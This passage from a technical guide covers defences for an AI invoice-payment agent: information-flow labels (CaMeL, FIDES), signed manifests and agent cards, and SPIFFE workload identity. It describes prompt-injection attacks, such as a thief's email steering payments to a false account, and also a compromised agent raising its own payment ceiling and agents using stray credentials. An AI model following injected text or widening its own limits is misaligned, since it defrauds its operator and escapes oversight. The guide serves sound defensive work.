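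For the two Wikipedia cases, Ji and colleagues recommend labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the refusals, but it would also remove the protection against hostile text on Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. Similarly, example.org could declare supplier mail trusted, which would let the agent work but remove the rule's protection.

SEAgent offers a better solution because its rules can also test a call's arguments. Example.org could add a specific rule that allows payments after the agent has read mail if the account is on a list. Someone would then have to keep the list up to date, as with an ordinary rule on arguments.

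### A label on each value

The alternative is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic form of this, the dual-LLM pattern. It pairs a privileged model that can call tools but never reads untrusted data with a quarantined model that reads the data but can't call tools.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, builds on this pattern. The privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and the quarantined model only processes text. In *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, CaMeL appears as an example of separating control flow, meaning which steps the agent takes, from data flow, meaning which values go into them. A plan of this kind for one invoice could be:

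```
mail    = read_mail()
inv     = extract(mail, "supplier, number, amount")
record  = lookup_supplier(inv.supplier)
pay_invoice(inv.number, inv.amount, record.account)
```

The values in `inv` come from the email and are untrusted, while the account comes from the register. A rule can require a trusted account but accept an untrusted amount of up to 5,000 euros, so the agent can pay A-7001 even though it has just handled supplier mail. An instruction in the email can't add a step, because the plan already exists when the quarantined model reads the email.

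This short plan still has one weakness. The email determines which supplier the agent looks up, so under a strict reading `record.account` also depends on untrusted data. Someone at Example.org has to decide, and write down, that an account from the register counts as trusted no matter who supplied the name. That decision is reasonable, since the worst outcome is a payment to the wrong known supplier.

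Ji and colleagues got past CaMeL with a request that the agent had no register to check against. A homeowner asked the agent to let in a family member whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to that message. The agent carried out the planned steps in the planned order and gave the attacker access. A rule based on the ID's source could have blocked the call, but it would also have blocked the genuine ID, because both were in the same message. Source labels can't separate true from false statements within one source, so the homeowner's agent needs something like example.org's register.

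Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, labels each variable for secrecy and integrity. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), it can hide and reveal data. While a value is hidden, the model works with a name that stands for it. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that such designs produce fewer unnecessary labels and keep a deterministic guarantee, but slow agents down considerably.

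Per-value labels can still spread too far. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES against its own system, NeuroTaint, which has a language model judge possible flows. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios, including these groups:

| Scenarios | Correct answer | FIDES flagged | NeuroTaint flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted data present but not passed on | No flow | 94 of 140 | 1 of 140 |
| Several sources on overlapping topics | No flow | 9 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
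| Data steers the agent without being copied | Flow | 17 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

FIDES raised a false alarm in about two thirds of the first group, probably because once the model reads a labeled value, everything it produces afterward carries that label. NeuroTaint did far better on that group, but its creators also built the benchmark, and NeuroTaint flagged every scenario in the second group. Ana's mail has a lot of that kind of overlap, since a thief's message and an honest invoice can name the same supplier and delivery.

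The third group shows a limit of FIDES's secrecy guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not cases where data decides what the agent does next. If a secret determines which of two harmless messages the agent sends, the recipient learns something about the secret, even though neither message contains it. The paper warns that such leaks can be efficient.

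### Letting some labels go

Several later systems try to keep the protection while blocking fewer legitimate calls. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and drops the labels of the rest, which it calls label creep. On AgentDojo, with an error level of 5%, it removed more label creep than any of seven other methods, and significantly more than six of them. No attack call passed the integrity policy, but the system kept the labels of only "almost all" attack inputs. Biba's proof depends on every label surviving, so a system that drops labels based on an estimate has a measured error rate instead of a proof. That may be a good trade for a tool that looks up delivery dates, but less so for one that makes payments.

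*Language-Based Agent Control* lets the second model, an assistant, keep using tools after it has read untrusted data, but the assistant's label then determines which tools it can use. At example.org, the assistant could read an email and still call `lookup_supplier`, but not `pay_invoice`. The paper compares this design with CaMeL on part of AgentDojo, using 21 ordinary tasks and five attacks. When the paper's design ran without any policies, most of its failures on ordinary tasks happened because the model refused to continue. A fair count of false refusals therefore has to separate refusals by the model from those caused by the rules.

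For outgoing mail, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* combines labels with a reading of the text. Its system, FlowSeal, uses code to track which data records the agent has encountered. Before a message leaves, a language model compares the draft with all of those records. Because it can check the draft against the competitor's record, it has a better chance of noticing an account number written out in words than a filter given only the outgoing text. It can still miss one, and the tracking can't make up for that, so Example.org would do well to keep the restriction on addresses as well.

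### Who may declare data trusted

These systems are only useful if someone can relax a label. Security engineers use "endorsement" for raising the integrity of data and "declassification" for releasing a secret. NIST calls whoever does either one a trusted subject. The surveys offer little guidance on how to choose these people, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists principled rules for relaxing labels as something the field still needs.

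The agent can't have this right, because instructions in an email could cause the agent to use it. The quarantined model can't have it either. Even if that model can return only a correctly formatted account number, the number could be B-9002.

Ana is the obvious candidate, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts human approval as a way to let an agent follow outside documents or release selected data. It also cites work in which the agent asks fewer questions because it plans its steps to avoid doubtful data. But Ana often knows no more about a new account than what is in the email. The numbers she types deserve some suspicion for the same reason, since she copied one of them from the list of invoices. The payment server should therefore check each number against the register, whoever supplied it.

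Someone also has to set the first labels. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label InjecAgent's 80 tools and compared its labels with those of human annotators. Overall agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (this measure corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement was lowest for sensitivity, at 0.77. The model rated a tool for opening web pages "low", while the human annotators rated it "moderate". The main rule no longer applies to that tool if it is labelled "low". Example.org has four tools, so an administrator can label them by hand. A company with hundreds could have a model draft the labels and people check the sensitive tools first.

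The clerk who maintains the register is best placed to endorse an account, because a phone call gives her evidence from outside the email. When she enters B-9002, she declares one number trusted for one supplier. The rest of the email, whether it came from the supplier or a thief, stays untrusted, including anything it says about other invoices. Declaring `read_mail` trusted would have the same effect on this payment, but it would also make every future email trusted.

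A small program can endorse account numbers automatically by comparing the account in an email with the one in the register and marking it as trusted if they match. The system then allows and refuses the same payments as the simpler rule that payments go only to accounts on file, so example.org gains little from tracking information for `pay_invoice` and can keep that rule. No register lists the texts that are safe to send, so for `send_mail` the gateway needs to track which records the agent has opened. A narrow tool such as `confirm_payment`, which sends a fixed text, can then be the one approved way to tell a supplier anything afterwards.

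## Signed manifests: what a signature on an agent's configuration proves

Every rule so far refers to the invoice agent by name, but what runs under that name can change. A developer can swap the language model or rewrite the prompt, and a publisher can change a tool's description. Example.org's rules would then apply to an agent that nobody had approved. A signed manifest ties the name to one approved configuration, so software can detect a change.

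### What a manifest can fix

More things shape an agent's behaviour than an ordinary program's, and several of them change while it runs:

| What shapes the agent | What a manifest can record | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Hash of the operator's instructions | Ana's requests and the rest of the context |
| Model | Name and version, or a hash of its files if example.org runs it | A hosted model behind the same name |
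| Tool definitions | Hash of each name, description and schema | The tool's code on another company's server |
| Policy | Hash of the rules | The supplier register that the rules consult |
| Code | Hash of the agent's software package | Anything it downloads after it starts |
| Retrieved data | Hash of a fixed set of documents | New mail and new supplier records |
| Memory | Hash of an approved starting state | Whatever the agent adds later |

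Manifests guard against someone changing the agent itself. They can't detect a thief's email, which arrives as new mail and leaves every recorded hash unchanged.

Hashes suit things that rarely change. The Python package *agent-manifest* records the memory an agent starts with, and someone has to renew the approval of that memory when it expires. For documents, the package uses a Merkle root, a single hash computed from the hashes of many pieces, which changes if any piece changes. This would work for a staff handbook, but Ana's mailbox would need a new hash with every message.

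*agent-signing*, another Python package, signs the names, descriptions and parameters of an agent's tools but not their source code. A developer could rewrite `pay_invoice` to pay every invoice twice, and the signature would still be valid.

### From a file to a signature

An invented manifest for the invoice agent, with the hashes shortened, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "invoice-agent",
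  "version": 7,
  "expires": "2026-12-31",
  "model": "example-model-2026-08",
  "prompt": "sha256:41c0...",
  "tools": {
    "read_mail": "sha256:7d12...",
    "lookup_supplier": "sha256:b3a8...",
    "pay_invoice": "sha256:05fe...",
    "send_mail": "sha256:c266..."
  },
  "limits": { "pay_invoice_max_eur": 10000 }
}
```

The last entry sets a ceiling of 10,000 euros per payment, while example.org's policy sets a limit of 5,000. If the gateway enforces both, the agent can pay at most 5,000 euros at a time. Administrators can change the policy at any time, but they need a new signed manifest to allow payments above 10,000 euros. The manifest doesn't include a hash of the policy, because then even a small edit to the policy would require a new signature.

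Signing and checking the manifest takes five steps:

1. A signing program converts the manifest to canonical JSON, a form in which the same data always gives the same bytes.
2. It computes a signature from these bytes with example.org's private key.
3. Example.org distributes the manifest and the signature together, for instance with the agent's software. An administrator installs the public key on the gateway separately.
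4. The gateway parses the manifest, rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature with the public key.
5. The gateway compares the recorded hashes with the tool definitions it receives, and the program that starts the agent does the same for the prompt.

The first step is necessary because JSON allows many ways to write the same data. According to *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for agents, common tools in Rust and Python put the fields in different orders. Without a canonical form, a signature made in one language would fail verification in the other even though the data hadn't changed.

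The usual solution comes from Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*. Their scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, writes numbers and text in one fixed way, and encodes the result in UTF-8. The manifest above becomes a single line, wrapped here for display:

```
{"expires":"2026-12-31","limits":{"pay_invoice_max_eur":10000},
"model":"example-model-2026-08","name":"invoice-agent",
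"prompt":"sha256:41c0...","tools":{"lookup_supplier":"sha256:b3a8...",
"pay_invoice":"sha256:05fe...","read_mail":"sha256:7d12...",
"send_mail":"sha256:c266..."},"version":7}
```

Two of the scheme's rules matter for security. It forbids duplicate field names. Otherwise a manifest could contain ceilings of 10,000 and 90,000 under the same name, and the signing program might use one while the gateway used the other. It also limits the precision of numbers. The values 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 are encoded identically, so a signature for one would also be valid for the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such long numbers as text, which is sensible for account numbers anyway.

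Several agent formats rely on RFC 8785, although it is an informational document and not an official internet standard. JSON Web Signature, a widely used standard, can avoid the need for it by encoding the exact bytes the signer used, but the signed file is then no longer readable as ordinary JSON.

Ed25519, the signature scheme in most of these formats, works with points on an elliptic curve. Let *B* be a fixed public point. The private key yields a secret number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aB*. Computing *A* from *a* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to go back. To sign a message *m*, the software derives a second secret number *r* from the private key and *m*, and computes

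*R* = *rB*

*k* = H(*R* ‖ *A* ‖ *m*)

*S* = *r* + *ka* (mod *L*)

where H is a hash function and *L* is a fixed prime number. The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*), which takes up 64 bytes. The gateway recomputes *k* and checks whether

*SB* = *R* + *kA*

This holds for a genuine signature because *SB* = *rB* + *kaB*.

### One changed character

If someone changes the ceiling from 10000 to 90000, the gateway computes a different *k*, so the two sides no longer match and the check fails. The check doesn't identify which character changed or whether the change mattered, so correcting a typo in the agent's name would also make it fail. Adding spaces, reordering fields or rewriting 10000 as 1e4 doesn't affect the result, because the canonical form removes these differences.

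Changing a character in the prompt does not invalidate the manifest's signature, because the manifest has not changed. Detecting the change requires comparing the hash recorded in the manifest with a hash of the current prompt, and how far that check can be trusted depends on who computes the second hash. In the sample code for *agent-manifest*, the caller supplies it. If the caller is the agent, a compromised agent can supply the recorded hash instead.

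The operator also has to decide what happens after a failed check. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* describes two modes for a program that loads tool servers for agents. If a server's signature is missing or invalid, the program refuses the server in strict mode, but in warn-only mode it logs a warning and loads the server anyway. New installations start in strict mode, while existing ones start in warn-only mode so that an upgrade doesn't stop them from working. An environment variable lets unsigned servers load, so the check is discretionary for anyone who can set that variable.

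### Four attacks on a signed configuration

A valid signature shows that the manifest's exact bytes were signed with a particular key. It doesn't show that the contents are safe, that the running agent matches the manifest, or that any software enforces the manifest's limits.

Signatures stop an outsider who alters or imitates a tool, but a hostile publisher can write a poisoned description and sign it. A publisher could also use its own key to sign a tool that unpacks email attachments and secretly keeps a copy of each one, and the signature would be valid. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions in MCP, presents signatures as a direct counter to tool poisoning, which is too broad a claim.

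Bernstein therefore also requires the publisher to be on the operator's list, and rejects an unlisted one "even if the math is correct". It also searches a server's source code for patterns associated with four known kinds of flaw, such as unsafe use of the shell. A tool that copies attachments by ordinary means might match none of these patterns, so the gateway and the network restrictions still have to limit what data it receives and where it can send it.

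**An old signed version.** Version 6 of example.org's manifest allowed payments of up to 50,000 euros. Its signature is as valid today as on the day someone made it, so an attacker who can replace files could put version 6 back. The gateway can prevent this rollback if it remembers the highest version it has accepted, *v*_last, and accepts a manifest of version *v* at time *t* only if

Verify(*public key*, *m*, *s*) = true, *v* ≥ *v*_last and *t* < *t*_expires

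The stored version number has to survive a restart, and the agent must not be able to change it. If version 8 is faulty, example.org has to sign version 7's contents again as version 9, because version 7 can't be reinstalled as it is.

An expiry date alone only limits how long an outdated manifest can pass. The sample manifest in *agent-manifest* is valid for 90 days, so an outdated one could pass for up to three months unless someone revoked it. The optional registry in *agent-signing* has a similar weakness. A verifier hashes the current setup and looks for a matching signature in the registry, so an older setup that someone once approved would still pass. The documented interface has no command to withdraw an entry.

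A thief who steals example.org's private key can sign a version 8 manifest with a ceiling of 90,000 euros, and it will pass every check above. Example.org can revoke the key by removing the matching public key from the gateway, but this also invalidates every genuine manifest signed with the stolen key, so someone has to sign those again. A date inside the manifest doesn't help to separate genuine signatures from forged ones, because the thief can write any date.

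Requiring several keys makes theft harder. If example.org needs signatures from two of three people, and a thief obtains each key independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least two is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 1%, that comes to about 0.03%. This figure is much too low if all three people keep their keys on the same server.

Some operators may use signing keys that an attacker doesn't need to steal, because the keys were copied from published examples and anyone can look up the private half. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a list of automated checks from a company that tests websites, includes a search for such keys.

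An administrator approves an outside tool described as reading the text of scanned invoices. A month later, the server returns a description with an added instruction for the model to send copies elsewhere. Researchers call this a rug pull, and *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, treats changeable tool definitions as a persistent weakness of the protocol.

The publisher's signature is little use here, because the publisher can sign the new description too. Example.org can detect the change if its own manifest records a hash of the approved definition and the gateway checks the definition it receives against that hash whenever it gets the list of tools. A manifest with only the tool's name would not be enough. *ETDI* achieves a similar effect through versions, since any functional change needs a new signature and a new authorization.

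This protection also flags harmless changes, such as when publishers correct spelling or add examples. Administrators will see many of these and may start to approve changes by reflex, as Ana might with payments. The protection also doesn't cover the tool's code, so a remote server can change what the tool does without changing its description, and checking the definition's hash won't detect it.

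### Who signed, and when to stop believing it

The wider software industry has worked on these problems for years. Three of its projects are often suggested for agents:

| Project | How a verifier knows the signer | Protection against old versions | After a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | A certificate ties a short-lived key to a login or a build system | None built in | The verifier stops accepting that identity |
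| The Update Framework | A root file lists the permitted keys | Version numbers and expiry dates | A new root file replaces the keys |
| OpenSSF model signing | A Sigstore identity, a certificate or a plain key | None built in | Depends on the method chosen |

Sigstore spares developers from guarding a private key for years. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for a fresh key. The software signs the file and discards the key, and a public log records the signature and its time. An attacker then has to take over the account or the build system, and the log may reveal the misuse. The verifier still has to specify whose signature it expects, since anyone with an account can sign.

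The Sigstore record on the download page of *agent-manifest* identifies the repository, the exact source version and the automated process that built the package. It also lists the repository as private, so a user can learn where the package came from but may be unable to read the repository's code.

Bernstein has postponed Sigstore verification because Ed25519 already protects the contents, but without Sigstore someone has to maintain the list of publishers' keys by hand. According to *Security Guarantees*, the documentation for agentsec, a tool for packaging agent extensions, the tool's signatures show whether anyone has altered packages but "not who signed them".

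The Update Framework was built for software updates, where attackers often try to reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Clients reject any version number lower than the one they have, and they check a file that expires quickly to find out whether they are missing an update. Important files can require several signatures. To replace a stolen key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file, which clients accept if enough of both the old and the new root keys have signed it. The whole framework may be excessive for a single gateway with a few manifests, so Example.org could adopt only the version check, the expiry date and the second signature.

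The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) signs a list of hashes covering every file in a model. This helps a company that downloads a model and runs it. If Example.org uses a hosted model, it has no files to check. In either case, a signature on the model would not cover the prompt or the tools.

### A description, a request or a ceiling

A payment limit of 10,000 euros in a manifest can have three different effects, depending on the software that reads the file. The software may treat the limit as a description for people who might use the agent, or as a permission request for an administrator to see before installation. If the same file is read as setting an enforced ceiling, the gateway refuses a payment of 12,000 euros.

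The *Agent Manifest* from AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, describes what an agent can do, how to call or install it, and which other agents it depends on. Each dependency entry points to that agent's own manifest, so a user can follow the chain. The manifest helps users choose an agent, and AGNTCY doesn't claim it does more than that. The format as documented has no signature and no enforced limits.

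In agentsec, a publisher uses an extension's manifest to request access to specific files, internet domains and commands. The installer compares these requests with the customer's rules and can refuse the extension if a rule forbids any of them. The documentation warns that the manifest is "a declaration, not an enforcement boundary". After installation, nothing in agentsec restricts what the extension does, and a publisher can request less than the extension actually uses.

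Scarab's *Agent Manifests* describes an upper limit on what an agent may do. Scarab's runtime reads the manifest when it starts an agent and uses it to configure Linux's own restrictions on files and system calls. The runtime also checks the agent's capabilities. The smallest example grants only the right to call a tool named `echo`. An operating system can enforce that kind of limit, but a limit on payments needs software that reads the amount in the call.

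*Agent Blueprint Protocol* separates the description of an agent from its settings for a particular environment, and warns that "protocol validity never grants authority". The system that runs the agent still decides whether it may act.

### Why an agent must not write its own manifest

In *What does agent security actually need from a framework?*, Rain_AMS asked other developers about a public manifest in which an agent would list its tools and safety limits. One of them called this "a claim, not a control", because a compromised agent would keep advertising a clean manifest. He recommended generating the manifest from the settings the runtime enforces and having the platform sign it without the agent's involvement.

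This is only a forum exchange, but the reasoning holds. An agent that can edit its manifest can raise its own ceiling, as it could with a writable settings file. Signing doesn't fix this if the agent has the signing key. The supplier's email could then lead the agent to write 90000 into the manifest and sign it, and the signature would pass the gateway's check.

Generating the file automatically also needs care. Rain_AMS later added a test that goes through 27 declared limits and fails if the file that should implement one of them is missing, but it would pass a file whose code didn't enforce anything.

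*Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, describes a server that can rewrite its public profile for each request and automatically sign the new text. Clients get a valid signature on text that nobody has reviewed. An intruder who controlled the server could have any profile signed, even without being able to copy the key. AG2 advises developers to keep the key outside the serving process where they can. For a manifest that sets a payment ceiling, example.org should go further and require a person to start each signature.

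### Signed Agent Cards

The most mature signed format is the Agent Card of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different organisations exchange tasks. A card contains an agent's name, address, skills and login methods. If example.org's agent wanted to ask a haulier's agent whether goods had arrived, it would read that agent's card first.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on agent cards. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that the client sends its work to the attacker. An attacker can also hide instructions in the card's descriptions, which the client may pass to its model. A signature helps against the false address if the client knows whose key to expect, but it doesn't protect the client from hostile text written by the signer.

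The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signatures optional and recommends that clients verify at least one before they trust an agent's card. The signer removes existing signatures and certain default values, converts the rest to the canonical JSON defined in *RFC 8785*, and signs it. The rules for default values are additional to *RFC 8785*. For example, the signer keeps an empty description because the field is mandatory, but removes an empty list of extensions. Verification software that keeps the empty list would compute different bytes and reject a genuine card.

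A card's signature may also include a web address where clients can fetch the public key. A client that accepts any address gains very little, because a forger can sign with a new key and point to it. agentsec warns against the same mistake with its own packages, because a key inside the signature file proves only that the file is consistent with itself. The specification also permits a store of trusted keys, which is safer. Ghumare writes that a client has to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

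The specification forbids using expired or revoked keys and allows several signatures on one card so that an operator can introduce a new key gradually. In AG2, one valid signature is enough, so a client that still trusts the old key will accept cards forged with it until someone removes that key. The verification steps don't compare a card with the last version seen, so an old card passes as long as its key is still accepted.

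AG2's client verifies card signatures only if the developer configures it to. Once verification is on, the client rightly rejects unsigned cards, because an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by deleting the signature. It also verifies cards from a cache or registry.

### How mature the formats are

A2A has reached version 1.0, and its software kits for Python and JavaScript include functions for signing and verification. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification. Lumar finds that cards are common within the agent platforms of Microsoft, AWS and Google, but it found no public website that verifiably publishes one, and it notes that nobody has independently measured adoption. These findings concern cards in general, and Lumar's checks accept unsigned ones.

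The evidence on signatures is even thinner. In May, Pico (2026) claimed in *Your Agent Card is Naked* that every card in production was unsigned. The post gives no sample, and Pico promotes a paid service for trust between agents. The post also contradicts itself by announcing that Pico's own card is now signed. That signature is in a field named `card_signature`, but the protocol uses `signatures`, so a client that follows the specification would probably treat the card as unsigned. The post doesn't establish that signed cards are rare, though they may well be.

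The Agent Manifest Specification v0.1, which *agent-manifest* implements, covers the most ground. Its ten artifacts are:

- the system prompt
- the policy
- the tool definitions
- the model's identity
- the document collection
- the approved memory
- a record of the agent's decisions
- the chain of delegation from a person to the agent
- the origin of the software
- records of human approval

The package is supposed to anchor all ten artifacts "at deployment", but a signature made then can't cover decisions the agent makes later, so the record of those decisions needs its own signatures. The package can also link a manifest to hardware evidence of what is running, which is part of workload identity. Its sample manifest includes only the prompt, the policy and the model. The software is an alpha release, and its developers describe the specification as "being submitted" to the Agentic AI Foundation,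 under the Linux Foundation. Example.org could use the list of artifacts without depending on the code.

For MCP tools, *ETDI* remains a proposal. A developer in the forum thread described it as mostly a paper with a reference implementation. Bernstein has working software for its own users, but it signs less than *ETDI* proposes. It signs the server's name, version and publisher, and optionally a hash of the software package. The signature covers the tool descriptions only through that hash. If a server fetches its descriptions from elsewhere after it starts, they can change while the signature stays valid.

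No format has become the standard, and the name is also in dispute. A separate project, also called *agent-manifest*, has its own schema and a public registry. *AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026) proposes another format in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that publishes internet standards. A company that asks a supplier for "an agent manifest" could receive any of these, so it should specify which fields it needs and which software will enforce them.

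## Workload identity: how a running agent proves what it is

A signed manifest records which invoice agent example.org approved, but any copy of the manifest has the same valid signature. So when a payment request arrives, the gateway also needs evidence about the program that sent it. Many companies use an API key for this, but a key provides very little information about the program using it.

### The trouble with API keys

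An API key is a long random string that a service gives to a customer and accepts like a password. Suppose example.org keeps the invoice agent's key for the gateway in a settings file. Any program that can read the file can send the key, and the gateway can't tell these programs apart. If a developer pastes the key into a test script, or the agent's software writes it to an error log, whoever finds it can act as the invoice agent from any machine until someone replaces the key.

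In its 2026 post on agent identity, NIST criticizes static keys because they don't prove identity and they give broad access to a service. A long-lived bearer token can at least carry a limit on its use, but it works for anyone who presents it, without proof that the token is theirs. Agents add to the risk because they carry credentials across many networks and tools. They can also come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

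Shared credentials cause another problem. If Ana gives the agent her own password, the payment server's log attributes every payment to her, and nobody can tell later which ones the agent made. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it.

The post has no figures on how often agents leak keys, and it overstates how broad keys are, since some services let customers restrict them. Its main point still holds, because a copied key works as well as the original. Replacing the key every day would give a thief less time to use it, but the agent would then need another secret to collect each new key. Workload identity removes the need for that other secret by identifying a program from what the platform can observe about it.

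### Names and documents in SPIFFE

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming running programs and letting them prove those names are theirs. It is a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project. The standard's overview, *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, compares a SPIFFE credential to a passport, which must be hard to forge and clearly belong to the person who presents it.

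The name is the SPIFFE ID. For the invoice agent it could be:

```
spiffe://example.org/agents/invoice
```

Here `example.org` is the trust domain and the rest is the path. SPIFFE leaves the meaning of the path to the administrator, so "invoice" has no effect until someone at example.org decides which programs may have that name. Nobody registers trust domains centrally, so a thief could set up another one called `example.org`. The real gateway would reject its documents because they would be signed with different keys.

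The passport is the SVID, a document that contains the SPIFFE ID and a signature from an authority in the trust domain. It has two established forms:

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Certificate with a public key | Signed JSON token |
| What the sender must prove | That it has the matching private key | Nothing beyond having the token |
| Typical use | Securing a whole connection | Accompanying a single request |
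| What a thief needs | The private key | The token |

An X.509-SVID works with mutual TLS, the version of the web's usual encryption in which both sides prove their identity. The agent signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, so copying the certificate isn't enough to impersonate it. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* allows exactly one SPIFFE ID per certificate, because several would complicate authorization and auditing.

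A JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so anyone who intercepts one can use it until it expires. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* specification limits the damage by requiring each token to have an expiry time and an audience, which is the service the token is for. If a token named both the gateway and example.org's file converter as audiences, an intruder in the converter could forward it to the gateway and pass as the invoice agent. The specification therefore strongly recommends a single audience and discourages broad ones such as "production".

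SPIFFE advises using X.509-SVIDs whenever possible. JWT-SVIDs are for cases such as when a proxy sits between the agent and the other program, so the agent's encrypted connection may end at the proxy.

A third form, the WIT-SVID, combines a token with a public key. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* requires the recipient to reject the token unless the sender proves that it has the matching private key. This removes the main weakness of the JWT-SVID, but the form is optional and still has "incubating" status. It builds on IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), an Internet-Draft.

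To check an SVID, the gateway needs the trust domain's public keys, which SPIFFE calls the trust bundle. Administrators can replace a key without interruption by publishing the new one before the old one expires. In an example from SPIFFE, the old certificate expires on 1 April and administrators add its replacement to the bundle on 15 February, so both work for about six weeks.

Removing a key from the bundle revokes the key only once the gateway fetches the new bundle. In the same example, the suggested interval between checks is 28 days. That is far too long if someone has stolen a signing key, because the thief could forge SVIDs for the whole trust domain until the next check. For bundles without a suggested interval, the specification recommends a relatively short one, such as five minutes.

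Programs get their SVIDs and bundles through the Workload API, which runs on the same machine. The API can't require a password, because a program that has just started may not have one. SPIFFE also forbids any identification method that needs the program's active participation. The software behind the API therefore has to identify the caller from outside, for instance by querying the operating system's kernel for the process that opened the connection. This means an agent can't choose its own name, even if an email leads it to claim a different one.

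### From registration entry to SVID

SPIRE is the reference implementation of SPIFFE. It consists of a SPIRE Server, which signs identities for the trust domain, and a SPIRE Agent on every machine. The SPIRE Agent is a background program with no language model.

First, an administrator registers the invoice agent. With commands like those in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, the entry might be:

```
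spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/finance-servers \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/agents/invoice \
    -selector unix:uid:1042
```

A selector is a property that SPIRE can verify. Under this entry, a process gets the invoice agent's name if it runs under Linux user number 1042 on one of the finance servers. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

1. The SPIRE Agent starts on a finance server and collects proof of which machine it is on. On AWS, this is usually a document that AWS issues for the virtual machine.
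2. The SPIRE Server asks AWS whether the document is genuine. If it is, the server gives the SPIRE Agent an SVID of its own. This is node attestation.
3. The SPIRE Server sends the registration entries that apply to this machine. The SPIRE Agent obtains the matching X.509-SVIDs in advance and stores them.
4. The invoice agent starts and calls the Workload API through a socket, a connection point on the same machine.
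5. The SPIRE Agent learns the caller's process ID from the kernel and looks up the properties of that process, such as its user number. This is workload attestation.
6. The SPIRE Agent compares these properties with the selectors and returns the matching SVID. If no entry matches, the caller gets an error.

The invoice agent keeps the connection open and receives a new X.509-SVID whenever SPIRE renews the old one. It has to ask for each JWT-SVID separately, because the request must name the audience. Developers never have to put a long-lived secret in the agent's settings.

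The identity is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. AWS confirms the machine, the kernel reports the process, and the administrator's entry connects the two to a name. An intruder who controls the kernel can give any program on that machine any user number. Taking over the SPIRE Agent would be equally serious, because it stores the keys for every identity on its machine. The SPIRE Server sends the agent only the entries for that machine, so the intruder would not get identities registered only for other machines.

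The choice of selectors matters just as much. If the only selector is user number 1042, any program running under that account gets the invoice agent's name. Example.org can require more properties, such as the program's location on disk. Evertrust, a security vendor, also lists the hash of the program file and the digest of its container image (a hash of the packaged software). These two hashes are harder for the wrong program to match, but someone has to update them with every new release.

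### Exchanging an SVID for access to OpenAI

An SVID is also useful outside example.org. If the invoice agent uses one of OpenAI's models, it needs a credential for OpenAI's API. This could be another key in a settings file, but OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* describes how the agent can instead exchange a JWT-SVID for a short-lived access token. "Federation" here means that OpenAI accepts identities that another organisation has issued.

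An administrator first tells OpenAI where example.org's identities come from and which SPIFFE ID may use which service account, an OpenAI account for software. The agent then requests a JWT-SVID for OpenAI from the Workload API and sends it to OpenAI, which checks these parts:

| Part of the JWT-SVID | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| `kid`, in the header | The identifier of one of example.org's public keys, which must verify the signature |
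| `iss` | The exact issuer that the administrator entered |
| `aud` | The exact audience that the administrator entered |
| `iat` and `exp` | Issue and expiry times that make the token valid now |
| `sub` | A SPIFFE ID with permission to use the requested service account |

SPIFFE requires only `sub`, `aud` and `exp`, so example.org has to make sure its tokens include the rest. OpenAI can fetch the public keys from an address that example.org publishes. It also accepts an uploaded copy, but someone has to update that copy before SPIRE starts signing with a new key.

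The match on `sub` determines which programs get access. An administrator can enter the full SPIFFE ID or a prefix that ends in a wildcard. The pattern `spiffe://example.org/agents/*` would also admit the agent that answers suppliers' questions, so OpenAI recommends exact IDs for privileged programs.

The administrator can then limit the access token to certain permissions, such as `api.model.request` for calling a model. If the administrator lists none, the token has all the rights of the service account. These permissions cover only OpenAI's API, so example.org's gateway still decides whether the agent may pay 1,840 euros to A-7001.

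In OpenAI's sample, the JWT-SVID has an `iat` of 1716235422 and an `exp` of 1716235722, which makes it valid for 300 seconds. That is only the sample's setting, since SPIFFE sets no upper limit. OpenAI does guarantee that an access token never outlives the SVID behind it. If the agent makes the exchange at time *t*, the access token's lifetime *L* satisfies

*L* ≤ *exp* − *t*

An agent that waits 60 seconds before the exchange therefore gets a token for at most 240 seconds.

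Without this limit, an SVID valid for five minutes could be exchanged for an access token valid for a day. Suppose example.org finds that an intruder has copied the agent's SVID, so it shuts down the agent and deletes its registration entry. SPIRE issues no more SVIDs under that name, and any access token the intruder obtained expires within five minutes. If access tokens lasted 24 hours, the intruder could keep using the service account until the next day, unless someone also blocked it at OpenAI.

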